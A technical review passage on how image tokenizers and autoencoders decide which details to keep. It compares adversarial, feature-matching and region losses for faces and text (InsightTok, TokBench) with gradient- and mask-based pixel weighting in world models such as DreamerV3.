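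Ordinary tokenizers don't give the encoder and decoder a shared random seed, so the first formula is closer to practice. For systems with limited shared randomness, *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Vector Gaussian Sources with Limited Common Randomness* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that keeping the bit allocation that is optimal for squared error adds an error of at most 29% of the total variance. This bound guarantees little for small features. In the toy example it is 2.9, more than the entire error of a random face.

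VQGAN's decoder also differs from the theory in having no random input, so any variety in the faces it produces has to come from the code. The decoder could vary the faces according to irrelevant details of the background, and a discriminator of limited size might not detect this. But if the encoder supplies the variety, the reconstruction loss is lower when that variety matches the real face. An ordinary adversarial loss may therefore have some indirect influence on what the code keeps, although none of these theorems shows that it does.

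### Comparing the copy with its original

Giving the discriminator both the code and the image would not help, because a random face fits the background code as well as the real face does. Chen and Khisti report that, for squared error without shared randomness, requiring realism separately for each code does not change the achievable error.

Giving the discriminator the original image helps. The discriminator then has to distinguish a pair of identical images from a pair containing the original and its reconstruction, so it can detect a reconstruction that shows a random face. The decoder can only avoid detection if the code contains the real face.

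Feature matching has a similar effect. It runs both images through the discriminator and penalizes the difference between their features. If errors in the face have weight $m_f$ in those features, a correct face adds 0 to the loss, an average one adds $m_f$ and a random one adds $2m_f$. The random face therefore scores worst of the three, whereas with the adversarial loss alone it scored as well as the real one. This is in effect a perceptual loss with the discriminator as its loss network, and the code again depends on the ratio $m_f/m_b$.

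A discriminator has an advantage over VGG because it needs no class labels, so it can't pass class knowledge on to the code. *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (2021) left the VGG loss out of its tests of unsupervised learning because that loss could leak such knowledge. A disadvantage is that the discriminator only needs features that separate copies from photographs. Once the decoder invents convincing faces, training no longer pushes the discriminator to represent whose face it is.

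### The perceptual masked autoencoder

Tukra, Hoffman and Chatfield (2022) tested discriminator features in *Improving Visual Representation Learning through Perceptual Understanding*. They trained a discriminator alongside a masked autoencoder that reconstructs ImageNet photographs with 75% of the patches hidden. Their feature-matching term compares the discriminator's features for the reconstructed and original photographs at several layers, as well as the correlations between those features. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the smaller of their two encoders, with a linear probe and after fine-tuning the whole encoder on labels.

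| Loss | Encoder-decoder shortcuts | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | no | 67.8% | 83.6% |
| Pixel error + multiscale SSIM | no | 71.2% | 84.1% |
| Pixel error + adversarial | no | – | 83.3% |
| The same + feature matching | no | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| Pixel error + multiscale adversarial | yes | – | 84.7% |
| The same + feature matching | yes | 75.6% | 85.3% |
| The same + feature matching | no | – | 83.2% |
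| StyleGAN2-type discriminator + feature matching | yes | 78.1% | 86.2% |
| StyleGAN2-type discriminator + feature matching | no | – | 84.5% |

With only the basic adversarial loss added, the encoder was slightly worse than with squared error, and training was unstable. Adding feature matching raised accuracy by 1.2 points. This fits the toy example, since only feature matching compares each copy with its own original.

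A multiscale discriminator connects directly to several layers of the decoder, which is thrown away after training. Tukra and colleagues therefore added shortcut connections between encoder and decoder layers so that more of the gradient would reach the encoder. Removing these shortcuts lowered performance by 2.1 points with the multiscale discriminator and by 1.7 points with a StyleGAN2 discriminator, a design borrowed from a well-known image generator.

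The multiscale adversarial loss without feature matching beat squared error, 84.7% against 83.6%. But that network also had the shortcuts, and no version with shortcuts was trained on pixel error alone, so the gain could come from the discriminator, the shortcuts or both.

A hand-designed SSIM loss with no discriminator achieved 3.4 of the 10.3 points that the best version gained on the linear probe. Each pass through the data took about four times as long as with squared error, although training the squared-error model for three times as many passes did not improve it significantly. Like the earlier classification tests, these accuracies don't show whether the encoder keeps a small face in the background.

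### Large autoencoders without a discriminator

Luo and colleagues trained Sim-VAE, the autoencoder used in their face-restoration method, without an adversarial loss. They used absolute pixel error, a perceptual loss and a light penalty on the code, and observed that a discriminator becomes unnecessary once the model has enough capacity. On test portraits, Sim-VAE's typical pixel error was about 2 grey levels out of 255, compared with about 8 for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder.

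Their main comparisons vary the architecture and the length of the code, not the adversarial loss, so this is an observation and not a controlled test. Sim-VAE also uses a long code, with 32 numbers for every 8-by-8-pixel block, compared with 4 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. With 16 numbers per block, Sim-VAE's LPIPS distance more than tripled, from 0.007 to 0.026.

The trade-off theorem suggests why a long code would make the discriminator unnecessary. If the code holds almost the whole image, the smallest possible error is close to zero, and so is twice that error. The averaging decoder has almost nothing left to average over, so its copies already look real. A code an eighth as long leaves the decoder much more to fill in.

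## What is gained by giving faces and text their own loss?

With a short code, the decoder has to fill in much of the picture, and most viewers mind mistakes in a face more than mistakes in a lawn. Perceptual and adversarial losses apply the same rule to every part of the image. Region weighting adds a separate or larger penalty for errors in chosen parts, usually faces and text. An engineer decides which parts to favour, a detector finds them, and often a network that specialises in them measures the error.

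### Face and object crops in Make-A-Scene

A generator trained on a tokenizer's codes can't draw a better face than the decoder can. For that reason Gafni, Polyak and colleagues (2022), in *Make-A-Scene*, added two region losses to the VQGAN-type tokenizer behind their text-to-image generator. A segmentation network first locates the faces in each training image. Training then cuts the same crops out of the original and the copy and passes both through a frozen face-embedding network, which turns a picture of a face into numbers that help to identify the person. The face loss is

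$$\mathcal L_{\text{face}}=\sum_k\sum_l \beta_l\,\big\|F_l(\hat c_k)-F_l(c_k)\big\|,$$

where $c_k$ is the $k$-th face in the original, $\hat c_k$ is the same crop of the copy, $F_l$ gives the features of layer $l$, and $\beta_l$ is a fixed weight for that layer. The size of the face in the picture doesn't appear in the formula, so a face in the back row of a crowd can add as much to the loss as one in a portrait. The second loss applies the same idea to crops of objects, with VGG in place of the face network.

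Make-A-Scene also has a separate tokenizer for segmentation maps, which users can edit to control the layout of a picture. Eyes, noses and lips often disappeared from the reconstructed maps, and Gafni and colleagues attribute this to the small number of pixels these features cover. This is the same problem as in the toy example of the background and the face, but with labels instead of colours. To fix it, they multiplied errors in five face-part classes by 20. They rejected a more general loss that favours every rare class, because it would also have favoured classes such as fruit and toothbrushes.

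To test the additions, raters compared 500 pairs of generated images, with five raters for each question. The majority preferred the image quality of the version with the face loss in 63.6% of pairs, and gFID fell from 19.16 to 14.45. The version with the object loss won 62.0% of comparisons on quality but only 53.5% on realism, and gFID rose from 7.55 to 8.70. That version also had twice the resolution in each direction, so the votes don't isolate the effect of the object loss. Because the raters judged generated images, the experiment can't show whether the encoder stored more about faces or the decoder drew them better.

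The tokenizer of Chameleon, a later Meta model that handles both text and images, builds on this design. The tokenizer's training doubled the share of images with faces. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) notes that this may skew its performance on other images.

### A text loss over the whole image

In *OCR-VQGAN*, Rodriguez, Vazquez and colleagues (2022) added a second perceptual loss to VQGAN to preserve text without marking where it is. The loss network is a frozen text detector called CRAFT. The formula is that of LPIPS without the fitted channel weights, averaged over the whole image. They trained on about 81,000 figures from research papers, where labels and thin lines carry most of the content.

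On held-out figures, adding the text loss and reducing the weight of LPIPS lowered rFID from 4.37 to 1.69 and the LPIPS distance from 0.15 to 0.07, compared with a VQGAN trained on the same figures. Even when Rodriguez and colleagues removed LPIPS from training, the text loss brought the LPIPS distance down to 0.10. LPIPS uses VGG features learned from photographs, so it probably gives poor guidance on line drawings. Small or vertical lettering still came out badly, as did lettering on an unusual background colour.

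The same tokenizer did poorly on photographs of text in natural scenes, with an rFID of 84.77 against 37.06 for a VQGAN trained on ImageNet. But a VQGAN trained on the figures without the text loss did even worse, at 133.97, so the narrow training data was probably the main cause. The copies had smoothed textures and emphasised lettering, as if the photographs were diagrams.

### Measuring whether text and faces survive

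Rodriguez and colleagues measured text quality with the same detector features they had trained on, so their scores are little evidence of whether anyone could read the result. *TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test by running text and face recognition on the copies.

The text half of TokBench contains 6,000 images with 76,126 words, drawn from eight datasets of street scenes and documents. Wu and colleagues removed words whose characters were too small to represent and kept only those their recogniser could identify in the original image. When the recogniser misreads a word in the tokenizer's copy, the error is therefore mostly due to the tokenizer. The face half contains 17,700 faces in 6,398 photographs taken in ordinary settings, often with several people in view.

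Text accuracy is the share of words that the recogniser gets exactly right, including capital letters. A second score gives partial credit:

$$1-\frac{D(s,\hat s)}{\max(|s|,|\hat s|)},$$

where $s$ is the recognised word, $\hat s$ is the correct one, and $D$ counts the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. If the copy of a sign turns STOP into STOF, its accuracy is 0 and its partial score is 0.75. For faces, a recognition network turns the original and the copy into lists of numbers, and face similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, with 1 for a perfect match.

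At 512 by 512 pixels, resizing the images alone leaves 96.5% of the words recognisable and gives a face similarity of 0.98. The original ImageNet VQGAN preserves 6.1% of the words and has a face similarity of 0.19. The 32-pixel-wide face in the earlier arithmetic belongs to the benchmark's small class, where VQGAN's similarity is only 0.08. The autoencoder of FLUX.1-dev, which stores continuous numbers and far more of them than VQGAN, preserves 87.6% of the words and has a face similarity of 0.86.

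Standard measures can rank tokenizers differently from tests of text and faces. At 256 by 256 pixels, UniTok, which uses several codebooks at once, preserved 44.6% of the words, against 37.0% for VA-VAE, a tokenizer with continuous codes. But VA-VAE scored better on rFID, LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR (squared error on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better). OmniTokenizer had a PSNR of 15.2, far below the VAR tokenizer's 20.0, yet it did better on both text and faces. An overall shift in colour could produce that result, since it raises the pixel error everywhere but leaves letters legible. *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (2026) cautions that low-level artifacts can dominate rFID, and that rFID may not reflect whether copies remain useful for tasks such as reading text.

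To support their claim that standard metrics don't always match human judgement, Wu and colleagues show pairs of image patches in which PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS give the visibly worse copy the better score. These are selected examples, and no rater study accompanies them. The new scores can miss errors that PSNR detects, because a word can remain recognisable while its colour or contrast is badly wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using them alongside the older measures.

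### How InsightTok works

*InsightTok* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines Make-A-Scene's crops with a text loss and tests the result on TokBench. Before training, a text detector draws boxes around the words in about 4 million images. A face detector draws boxes around the faces in about 8 million images and marks the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.

During training, the tokenizer reconstructs the whole image, and the stored boxes determine which crops to take from the original and the copy. Each text crop is stretched or shrunk to 32 by 128 pixels. Faces need an extra step because they appear at different angles and sizes. For each face, Yue and colleagues find the scale $s$, rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that bring its five marked points $p_k$ as close as possible to the points $p_k^*$ of a standard face:

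$$\min_{s,R,t}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\|sRp_k+t-p_k^*\|^2.$$

They apply the same transformation to the original and the copy, so the loss still measures errors in the copy, such as a displaced eye, but no longer depends on the tilt of the head.

A frozen text recogniser then processes the text crops, and a frozen face recogniser processes the faces. For each crop, the loss is the squared difference between the original's features and the copy's, averaged over several layers and over the positions in each layer. This loss is multiplied by the crop's share of the image area and added to the ordinary VQGAN losses. The text and face totals each have a multiplier, 1 by default.

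Training has three stages:

1. The whole tokenizer trains for 200,000 steps on general images with the ordinary losses.
2. It trains for another 40,000 steps with the text and face losses, mostly on images that contain text or faces.
3. The encoder and codebook are frozen, and the decoder alone trains for 40,000 steps with both multipliers reduced to 0.1.

The detectors run only once, before training begins, and the added recognisers lengthen each training step by about 2%.

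### What the area weights do

It would be natural to assume that the area weights make small faces count for more. In fact they cancel most of the advantage that a separate crop would give. Suppose a crop contains $P_n$ of the image's $P$ positions, and $e_p$ is the error at position $p$. The average over the crop, multiplied by the crop's share of the area, is

$$\frac{P_n}{P}\cdot\frac{1}{P_n}\sum_{p\in n}e_p=\frac1P\sum_{p\in n}e_p.$$

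This is what the crop would have contributed to an average over the whole image. In InsightTok this is only approximately true, because resizing changes the number of positions, but a small face still has a small weight. The emphasis must therefore come mainly from the recognisers' features and the two multipliers.

The toy example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that the recogniser penalizes an error in the face $k$ times as heavily as the pixel loss does, and that the multiplier is $\alpha$. With area weights, the total weight on the face is

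$$w=1+\alpha k,$$

regardless of the face's size. Without them, a face that covers one in 256 of the pixels has a weight of $1+256\alpha k$. In the earlier photograph, a code of one number switched to the face only when $w$ exceeded 255. With $\alpha=1$, this requires $k$ to be above 254 with area weights, but only about 1 without them.

Real tokenizers arrange their codes in a grid, so they don't make such an all-or-nothing choice. InsightTok uses one code for each 16-by-16-pixel block, so a 32-pixel face that lines up with the grid gets four codes whatever the loss. With 16,384 codebook entries, each code holds 14 bits, so the face gets 56. Neighbouring codes can hold a little more information about the face, since the encoder looks beyond each block. The region loss can't give a small face many more codes than a patch of wall of the same size, so it mainly affects what those bits encode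 and how many codebook entries are suited to faces.

Yue and colleagues tested the effect of the area weights. Removing them raised text accuracy from 53.1% to 55.2% and face similarity from 0.36 to 0.42, but made the rest of the image worse, with rFID rising from 0.69 to 1.11 and PSNR falling from 23.64 to 22.41. They use area weights because small crops are hard to reconstruct and would otherwise dominate training. The weights protect the background at the expense of the small regions that most needed extra weight. The comparison gives only averages over all sizes, so the weights could reduce similarity for small faces by more than the average drop from 0.42 to 0.36.

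### Results at the same code size

Every tokenizer in the table encodes a 512 by 512 image as 1,024 codes from a codebook of 16,384 entries. LlamaGen, Open-MAGVIT2 and IBQ are recent general-purpose tokenizers without region losses. Text and face scores come from TokBench, and rFID and PSNR from ImageNet.

| Tokenizer | Text accuracy | Face similarity | rFID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | 6.12% | 0.19 | 1.27 | 22.24 |
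| OCR-VQGAN | 12.76% | 0.19 | 16.67 | 21.49 |
| LlamaGen | 15.01% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 22.80 |
| Open-MAGVIT2 | 20.62% | 0.26 | 1.20 | 23.31 |
| IBQ | 24.16% | 0.27 | 0.64 | 23.39 |
| InsightTok without region losses | 30.89% | 0.29 | 0.60 | 23.65 |
| InsightTok | 53.05% | 0.36 | 0.69 | 23.64 |

InsightTok more than doubles IBQ's text accuracy, with a slightly worse rFID and a slightly better PSNR. InsightTok without the region losses is a fairer baseline, and it already beats IBQ by 6.7 points in text accuracy. The region losses account for the other 22.2 points, and for 0.07 of the 0.09 gain in face similarity. They worsen rFID from 0.60 to 0.69 and leave PSNR almost unchanged.

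Specialising an encoder can make it worse at reconstructing other kinds of images. OCR-VQGAN preserves twice as many words as the original VQGAN, but its rFID on ordinary photographs is 16.67. The likely cause, as with its results on scene-text photographs, is that it was trained on paper figures. InsightTok avoided this partly by training on general images first and keeping a small share of them in the second stage.

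Small details remain a problem, although InsightTok improves on IBQ. It preserves 16.4% of small words, compared with 2.3% for IBQ. Its similarity for small faces is 0.16, compared with 0.12 for IBQ, so these faces still hardly look like the same people.

A tokenizer with a larger code can still do better on faces than InsightTok. UniTok, which InsightTok's main comparison omits, had a face similarity of 0.44 in the TokBench results at this resolution, although its text accuracy was slightly lower at 50.1%. UniTok's several codebooks give it more bits per position, so this doesn't contradict InsightTok's advantage at equal size. Within InsightTok, the region losses improved both scores more than a larger codebook did. Quadrupling the codebook without these losses raised text accuracy by 4.6 points and face similarity by 0.02. Adding the losses to the larger codebook raised them by another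 20.2 points and 0.09.

Chameleon's results also fit the idea that a tokenizer improves mainly at what its training emphasises. It has half as many codebook entries as LlamaGen, Open-MAGVIT2 and IBQ, but scores slightly higher than all three on faces, at 0.28. Its text accuracy is lower than theirs, at 11.55%. But the tokenizers also differ in data and architecture, so this is weak evidence about the face loss.

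### Separating the loss from the data

The second stage of InsightTok's training changes the images as well as the loss, and adding pictures of text might improve text reconstruction even without the new loss. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding 230,000 text-rich images to ImageNet when they trained a VQGAN. Text accuracy rose only from 2.96% to 3.93% with one code per 16-by-16 block, and from 25.99% to 27.51% with one per 8-by-8 block, so using smaller blocks helped far more than adding text-rich images.

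Yue and colleagues ran their own controlled tests on a smaller InsightTok, with 111 million parameters instead of 426 million and no third stage.

| Training of the smaller InsightTok | Text accuracy | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No region losses | 23.52% | 0.27 |
| Both losses, decoder only | 24.15% | 0.28 |
| Text loss only | 41.36% | 0.27 |
| Face loss only | 23.47% | 0.37 |
| Both losses, 90% of regions dropped | 30.08% | 0.30 |
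| Both losses, 50% of regions dropped | 37.37% | 0.34 |
| Both losses, all regions | 40.64% | 0.35 |

Each loss improves only its own target. If the gains came from extra pictures of text and faces, the text score should also have risen in the run with only the face loss, assuming the training images stayed the same. This result and the TokBench experiment make the loss the likely cause of most of the improvement.

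Make-A-Scene left open whether a change in the loss can alter which details an encoder keeps. The decoder-only test provides some of the clearest evidence so far that it can. With the encoder and codebook frozen, the region losses raised text accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 17.1 points when the whole tokenizer could change. The frozen codes evidently lacked the information a decoder needs to draw the right letters, and training the encoder added it.

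Yue and colleagues also replaced their text loss with the one from OCR-VQGAN, and accuracy in the smaller model fell from 40.64% to 28.19%. Location alone can't explain the gap, though they think the image-wide loss is less sensitive to text because it isn't localised. With area weights, a crop counts for about as much as it would in an image-wide average. The loss networks also differ. OCR-VQGAN uses a detector, which has to find characters but not identify them, so it doesn't need to distinguish an "e" from an "o" in the same place, as a recogniser does. Enlarging small crops before the comparison may also help. Applying the recogniser to the whole image, or the detector to the crops, would separate these explanations.

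The test for text is more independent of the training loss than the test for faces. InsightTok trains with one text recogniser, and TokBench tests with another, PARSeq. For faces, Yue and colleagues cite the same recognition method, ArcFace, for both the loss and the test, so some of the gain could reflect features that this kind of network uses but that don't matter to people. They report no study in which people judged the reconstructed faces or words.

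### From copies to generated images

Yue and colleagues tested whether the gains carry over to generation by training two image generators with 7 billion parameters in the same way, one on InsightTok's codes and the other on LlamaGen's. They asked for 200 English quotations on blank backgrounds. The partial-credit text score was 95.8% with InsightTok and 79.9% with LlamaGen. In pictures of crowds, an automatic measure of face quality was 23.33 with InsightTok and 22.29 with LlamaGen. Scores on two general tests of how well images match their prompts hardly differed.

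The better tokenizer led to better text and faces in generated images, at least by these measures. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the region losses. InsightTok preserves 30.9% of words in TokBench even without those losses, compared with 15.0% for LlamaGen's tokenizer, and Yue and colleagues didn't train a generator on that version of InsightTok. The generator's training also matters. Janus-Pro, whose design both generators largely follow, scored 32.3% on the same quotations. Most of the improvement over Janus-Pro appeared even with LlamaGen's tokenizer, because Janus-Pro used a lower resolution and didn't have the synthetic text images that Yue and colleagues added.

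### Who chooses the regions?

Unless a mask or a controller supplies the weights, an engineer has to list which features get extra weight. Gafni and colleagues included eyes but not toothbrushes. Yue and colleagues chose text and faces, citing gaze research by Cerf and colleagues among other work. Both choices are sensible, but neither team asked people which errors in a copy bothered them most. Make-A-Scene's example of an unimportant class might be the main subject for someone looking at a picture of a fruit stall.

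A detector doesn't have to find every region. When Yue and colleagues discarded half of the detected regions at random, the smaller model kept about four fifths of its gain in text accuracy. With 90% discarded, it still kept more than a third. The encoder evidently applies what it learns from some words to others. Real detectors, however, are more likely to miss blurred, tilted or partly hidden regions, and if they miss nearly all text of one kind, the encoder has few examples of it to learn from. A recogniser can also fail on regions the detector finds. Yue and colleagues warn that face recognisers may pass on demographic biases from their training data. If a recogniser's features barely distinguish certain people's faces, the loss hardly penalises the tokenizer for confusing them.

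The best available evidence on regions without their own loss comes from the runs with a single loss. With only the text loss, face similarity stayed at 0.27. With only the face loss, text accuracy was almost unchanged. When the second loss was added, text accuracy fell slightly, from 41.36% to 40.64%, and face similarity fell from 0.37 to 0.35. Leaving a region without its own loss therefore seems to do it little harm but no good, and adding losses for more regions may weaken the effect on each.

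Hands are an obvious candidate for a loss of their own. *VQRAE* (2025), a tokenizer for both image understanding and generation, still has trouble with text and crowded scenes, and its generated images show artifacts in fingers and faces. *Do Motion Tokenizers for Co-Speech Gesture Generation Encode Gesture Semantics?* (2026) reports a similar problem in body-movement tokenizers: those trained only on reconstruction preserve the upper body but average out hand poses, because hands are much smaller in scale. *HanDrawer* (2025) gives hands their own absolute pixel error, but it does so when training an image generator, so it doesn't show how such a loss would affect an encoder. A tokenizer could use the same penalty, but this would increase the weight on hands without using a recogniser's features, which InsightTok's results suggest matter a great deal.

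InsightTok's treatment of text covers only English, and Yue and colleagues leave other languages to future work. The text detector might still find a sign in Thai, but a recogniser trained on English letters may not produce features that distinguish Thai characters. TokBench wouldn't reveal this failure, because it excludes words with characters outside its recogniser's vocabulary. rFID on ImageNet would probably miss it too, for the same reason that it is a poor measure of small faces.

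## Can the weights be computed instead of chosen by hand?

Giving faces and text their own losses protects only the features that an engineer thought to list. A more general method computes a weight for every pixel of every image:

$$\mathcal L(x,\hat x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x)\,(\hat x_i-x_i)^2$$

Plain squared error sets every $w_i$ to 1. If the weights must average 1, some pixels can gain weight only when others lose it. The weights can come from a prediction of where people look, from a mask over chosen objects, or from a controller, a program that picks actions from images. With a controller, $w_i$ depends on how strongly pixel $i$ affects the action.

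### Predicted gaze

A saliency network predicts where people will look in an image. *Good, Cheap, and Fast* (2024) uses one, EML-net, for image compression. The method fits a small network to each picture, so it has no general encoder. Its loss compares local statistics of the compressed copy and the original, and a parameter $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood at each position. A small $\sigma$ requires a close match to the pixels, while a large one requires only a similar texture. The paper tests both a constant $\sigma$ and a map of $\sigma$ values derived from predicted gaze.

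In their human rating study, HiFiC, an older neural method, gave slightly better visual quality for the same number of bits, but its decoder needed over a hundred times as much computation. The study compared whole compression methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of gaze.

*Conditional Hallucinations for Image Compression* (2024) offers more direct human evidence for computed weights, although it computes one weight per picture, not one per pixel, to set how much the perceptual losses count. In 1,531 comparisons by 40 people, the method beat HiFiC at low, medium and high bit rates. At low bit rates, the researchers also tested a version with the same weight for every picture, and its performance fell to nearly HiFiC's level. People evidently noticed the difference, but the experiment didn't test how the weight should vary within a picture.

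Gaze maps are useful for 360-degree images because a viewer sees only part of the scene at a time. *Saliency-aware End-to-end Learned Variable-Bitrate 360-degree Image Compression* (2024) uses them to compress these images, and *How Much Does Saliency Accuracy Matter for Saliency-Guided 360-degree Image Compression?* (2026) examines how accurate they need to be. But even a perfect map would describe how people look at the original image, and a badly reconstructed patch of wall could attract attention that the original wall didn't.

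### Weights from a finished controller

Controllers are easier to test than gaze maps, because a controller's score drops if the copy lacks something it needs. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, started from agents that had already learned to play Atari games. They trained a variational autoencoder with 100 code numbers on 10,000 frames of each agent's play. Its pixel weights were

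$$w_i=\frac{|\partial\pi/\partial x_i|}{\sum_j|\partial\pi/\partial x_j|},$$

where $\pi$ is the output of the agent's policy, the rule that selects its actions. (They used a variant of the gradient called guided backpropagation.) A second loss term penalised any difference between the agent's outputs for the original and for the copy.

They then made each agent play from the copies instead of the real screen. They added no distractor, so the only background was the game's own. The scores are averages over 20 runs.

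| What the agent played from | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Copies, plain autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Copies, pixel weights | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Copies, pixel weights and action term | 14 | 109 | 31 |

Pong's ball covers only a few pixels, and the plain autoencoder mostly left it out. The pixel weights recovered about half of the lost score, and the action term recovered the rest. In Q*bert, neither addition came close to restoring the original score.

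The action term is a perceptual loss that uses the agent as its loss network. For a small error $e$ and a controller with a single output and gradient $g$, it penalises $(\sum_i g_ie_i)^2$, whereas weights based on the gradient penalise $\sum_i|g_i|e_i^2$. The action term therefore depends on whether the errors together change what the controller does, while pixel weights treat each error separately.

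A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, which may say little about the effect of removing an object. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, therefore computed weights by occlusion. They slid a blank patch over the image and recorded how much the output of a fixed controller $C$ changed. Let $I^{(q)}$ be the image $I$ with patch $q$ blanked out, and let $N_i$ be the number of patches that cover pixel $i$. Then

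$$H_i=\frac1{N_i}\sum_{q\ni i}\big|C(I^{(q)})-C(I)\big|,\qquad w_i=w_l+(w_h-w_l)\,\psi_i,$$

where $\psi_i$ is $H_i$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each image, and $w_l$ and $w_h$ are the lowest and highest weights.

This experiment provides less evidence about encoders, because Geng and colleagues trained only a decoder, which draws a camera image from known quantities such as a cart's position. They included no distractor task and no unweighted baseline. They did compare results with and without an action term like the one in the Atari experiment. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, adding the term reduced the controller's average error from 0.248 to 0.018, while the squared pixel error rose from 0.0023 to 0.0029. As in Pong, weighting the pixels wasn't enough to make the controller behave as it would with real images.

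### Agents that learn from a world model

A world model is a learned simulator of an agent's surroundings. In DreamerV3, a widely used design, an encoder turns each frame into a code, and another network predicts how the code will change after an action. The agent then trains on these predictions. The encoder learns largely by reconstructing the frames, so a busy background can take up much of the code.

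Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, built a distractor to exploit this weakness. In the Cheetah Run task, where an agent has to make a simulated cheetah run, they put a 16-by-16 grid of random colours behind the cheetah and changed the grid at every step. The time and the agent's previous action determined which of 2,500 grids appeared, so the world model could learn to predict them, although this didn't help the agent run. DreamerV3 reproduced the grids accurately but not the cheetah. When the researchers instead chose the same grids at random, the agent learned to run despite them.

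Their remedy weights each pixel by the policy's gradient, averaged over the object that contains the pixel. If $a$ is the sum of the numbers that make up the action, and $S(i)$ is the segment around pixel $i$ found by a general segmentation network, then

$$W_i=\frac{1}{|S(i)|}\sum_{j\in S(i)}\left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j}\right|,\qquad w_i=0.9\,\frac{W_i}{\overline W}+0.1,$$

where $\overline W$ is the image's average $W_i$. Averaging over segments reduces noise, since gradients can vary sharply between neighbouring pixels.

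With the coloured grids, DreamerV3 scored an average of 158.4 over three runs, and the full method scored 383.1. But the full method also penalises the encoder for storing the previous action, which the world model already receives separately. The ablations show how much each part contributed.

| Pixel weights | Penalty on storing the action | Score with coloured grids | Score without distractor |
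|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 158.4 | 521.1 |
| None | yes | 324.4 | 674.2 |
| Gradient averaged over segments | no | 231.2 | 653.9 |
| Gradient averaged over segments | yes | 383.1 | 712.3 |
| Raw gradient | no | 379.0 | 418.2 |
| Raw gradient | yes | 188.4 | 742.1 |

The penalty alone accounts for about three quarters of the gain. The segment-averaged weights contribute roughly a quarter to a third, depending on which part is added first. Raw gradients did nearly as well as the full method with the grids but worse than DreamerV3 without the grids, and adding the penalty to raw gradients reversed this pattern. Each version was run only three times, so the individual numbers are weak evidence.

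The same method raised the Cheetah Run score from 243.8 to 408.6 with driving videos in the background. On Hopper Stand, a harder balancing task, only one of three runs succeeded with the coloured grids. An agent without a world model, whose encoder trains directly on the task, scored 565.1 on Cheetah Run with the grids. If only the task matters, reconstruction may not be the best way to train the encoder.

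*Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) uses masks instead of gradients. A person decides which objects matter, and a segmentation model adapted with one to ten labeled examples finds them in every frame. The decoder then has to reproduce the image with everything else blacked out. Storing the background no longer reduces the error, because the target doesn't contain it. In the toy example, masking would reduce the background's variance from 9 to 0.

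Segmentation models sometimes miss part of an object, such as a leg, and the target then wrongly shows black there. Kim and colleagues therefore train a second decoder to predict the mask from the world model's state, which carries information over from earlier frames. Where this decoder marks a pixel as relevant and the segmentation model doesn't, they ignore the error:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_i(1-u_i)(\hat x_i-m_ix_i)^2.$$

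Here $m_i$ is 1 inside the segmentation mask and 0 outside, and $u_i$ is 1 where the two masks disagree in this way and 0 elsewhere. They call this a selective loss.

With driving videos as the background, unweighted DreamerV3 failed on all six control tasks. With perfect masks, the agent generally did about as well as DreamerV3 did without any distraction. With masks from a model adapted on a single example, the selective loss scored 619 on Cheetah Run and 730 on Walker Run, compared with 486 and 557 when the loss counted every pixel. The scores on Cartpole Swingup were much closer, at 730 and 719. All these scores are averages over four runs.

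Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, let the world model learn its own mask. A small network predicts an attention value $\theta_k$ between 0 and 1 for each cell of an 8-by-8 grid, using the world model's previous state. Training draws a random mask $m$ from these values, and the encoder receives only the masked image. Leaving out the ordinary terms for predicting future states, and writing the reconstruction term as a squared error, the loss is

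$$\frac1N\sum_i(\hat x_i-m_ix_i)^2+0.1\cdot\frac1{64}\sum_k\theta_k+\|\hat a-a\|^2.$$

The second term keeps the mask small. The third uses a network to predict the agent's last action $a$ from the change between consecutive encoder outputs. Without this third term, the model could lower its loss by masking nearly everything.

Islam and Huber used a new natural background at every step as the distractor. TaskSense averaged 490.2 over six tasks and five runs, compared with 397.0 for DreamerV3. On Cheetah Run, the scores were 401.6 and 267.3. Islam and Huber consider random backgrounds harder than continuous video, whereas Hutson and colleagues found random grids easier than predictable ones. The difficulty probably depends on the kind of background.

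Without distractors, TaskSense averaged 708.4 and DreamerV3 averaged 777.3. Islam and Huber describe this as matching DreamerV3. But on Walker Run, TaskSense scored 474.0 to DreamerV3's 723.9, so a mask that removes a distracting background can evidently also remove something useful.

### A feature that the policy doesn't use yet

Weights from a policy that is still learning create a circular problem. The policy receives the code $z=f(x)$, so its sensitivity to the image is

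$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial a}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}.$$

If the code doesn't contain the face, the second factor is zero for changes in the face. If the code contains the face but the policy hasn't learned to use it, the first factor is zero in that direction. In both cases the face gets no weight, so training does little to make the encoder store it.

Hutson and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. They address it with the 0.1 in the weight formula, which leaves every pixel some weight. The toy example shows when this might fail. Suppose the background and the face cover equal areas, and the code of one number holds only the background. The policy can respond only to the background, so the weights are 1.9 for the background and 0.1 for the face. The weighted error is 0.1 with this code, and would be $1.9\times9=17.1$ if the code switched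 to the face. If the code instead starts with the face and the policy uses it, the weights are reversed. The weighted error is then 0.9, and would be 1.9 if the code switched to the background. Each code produces weights that preserve it, so the outcome depends on where training starts.

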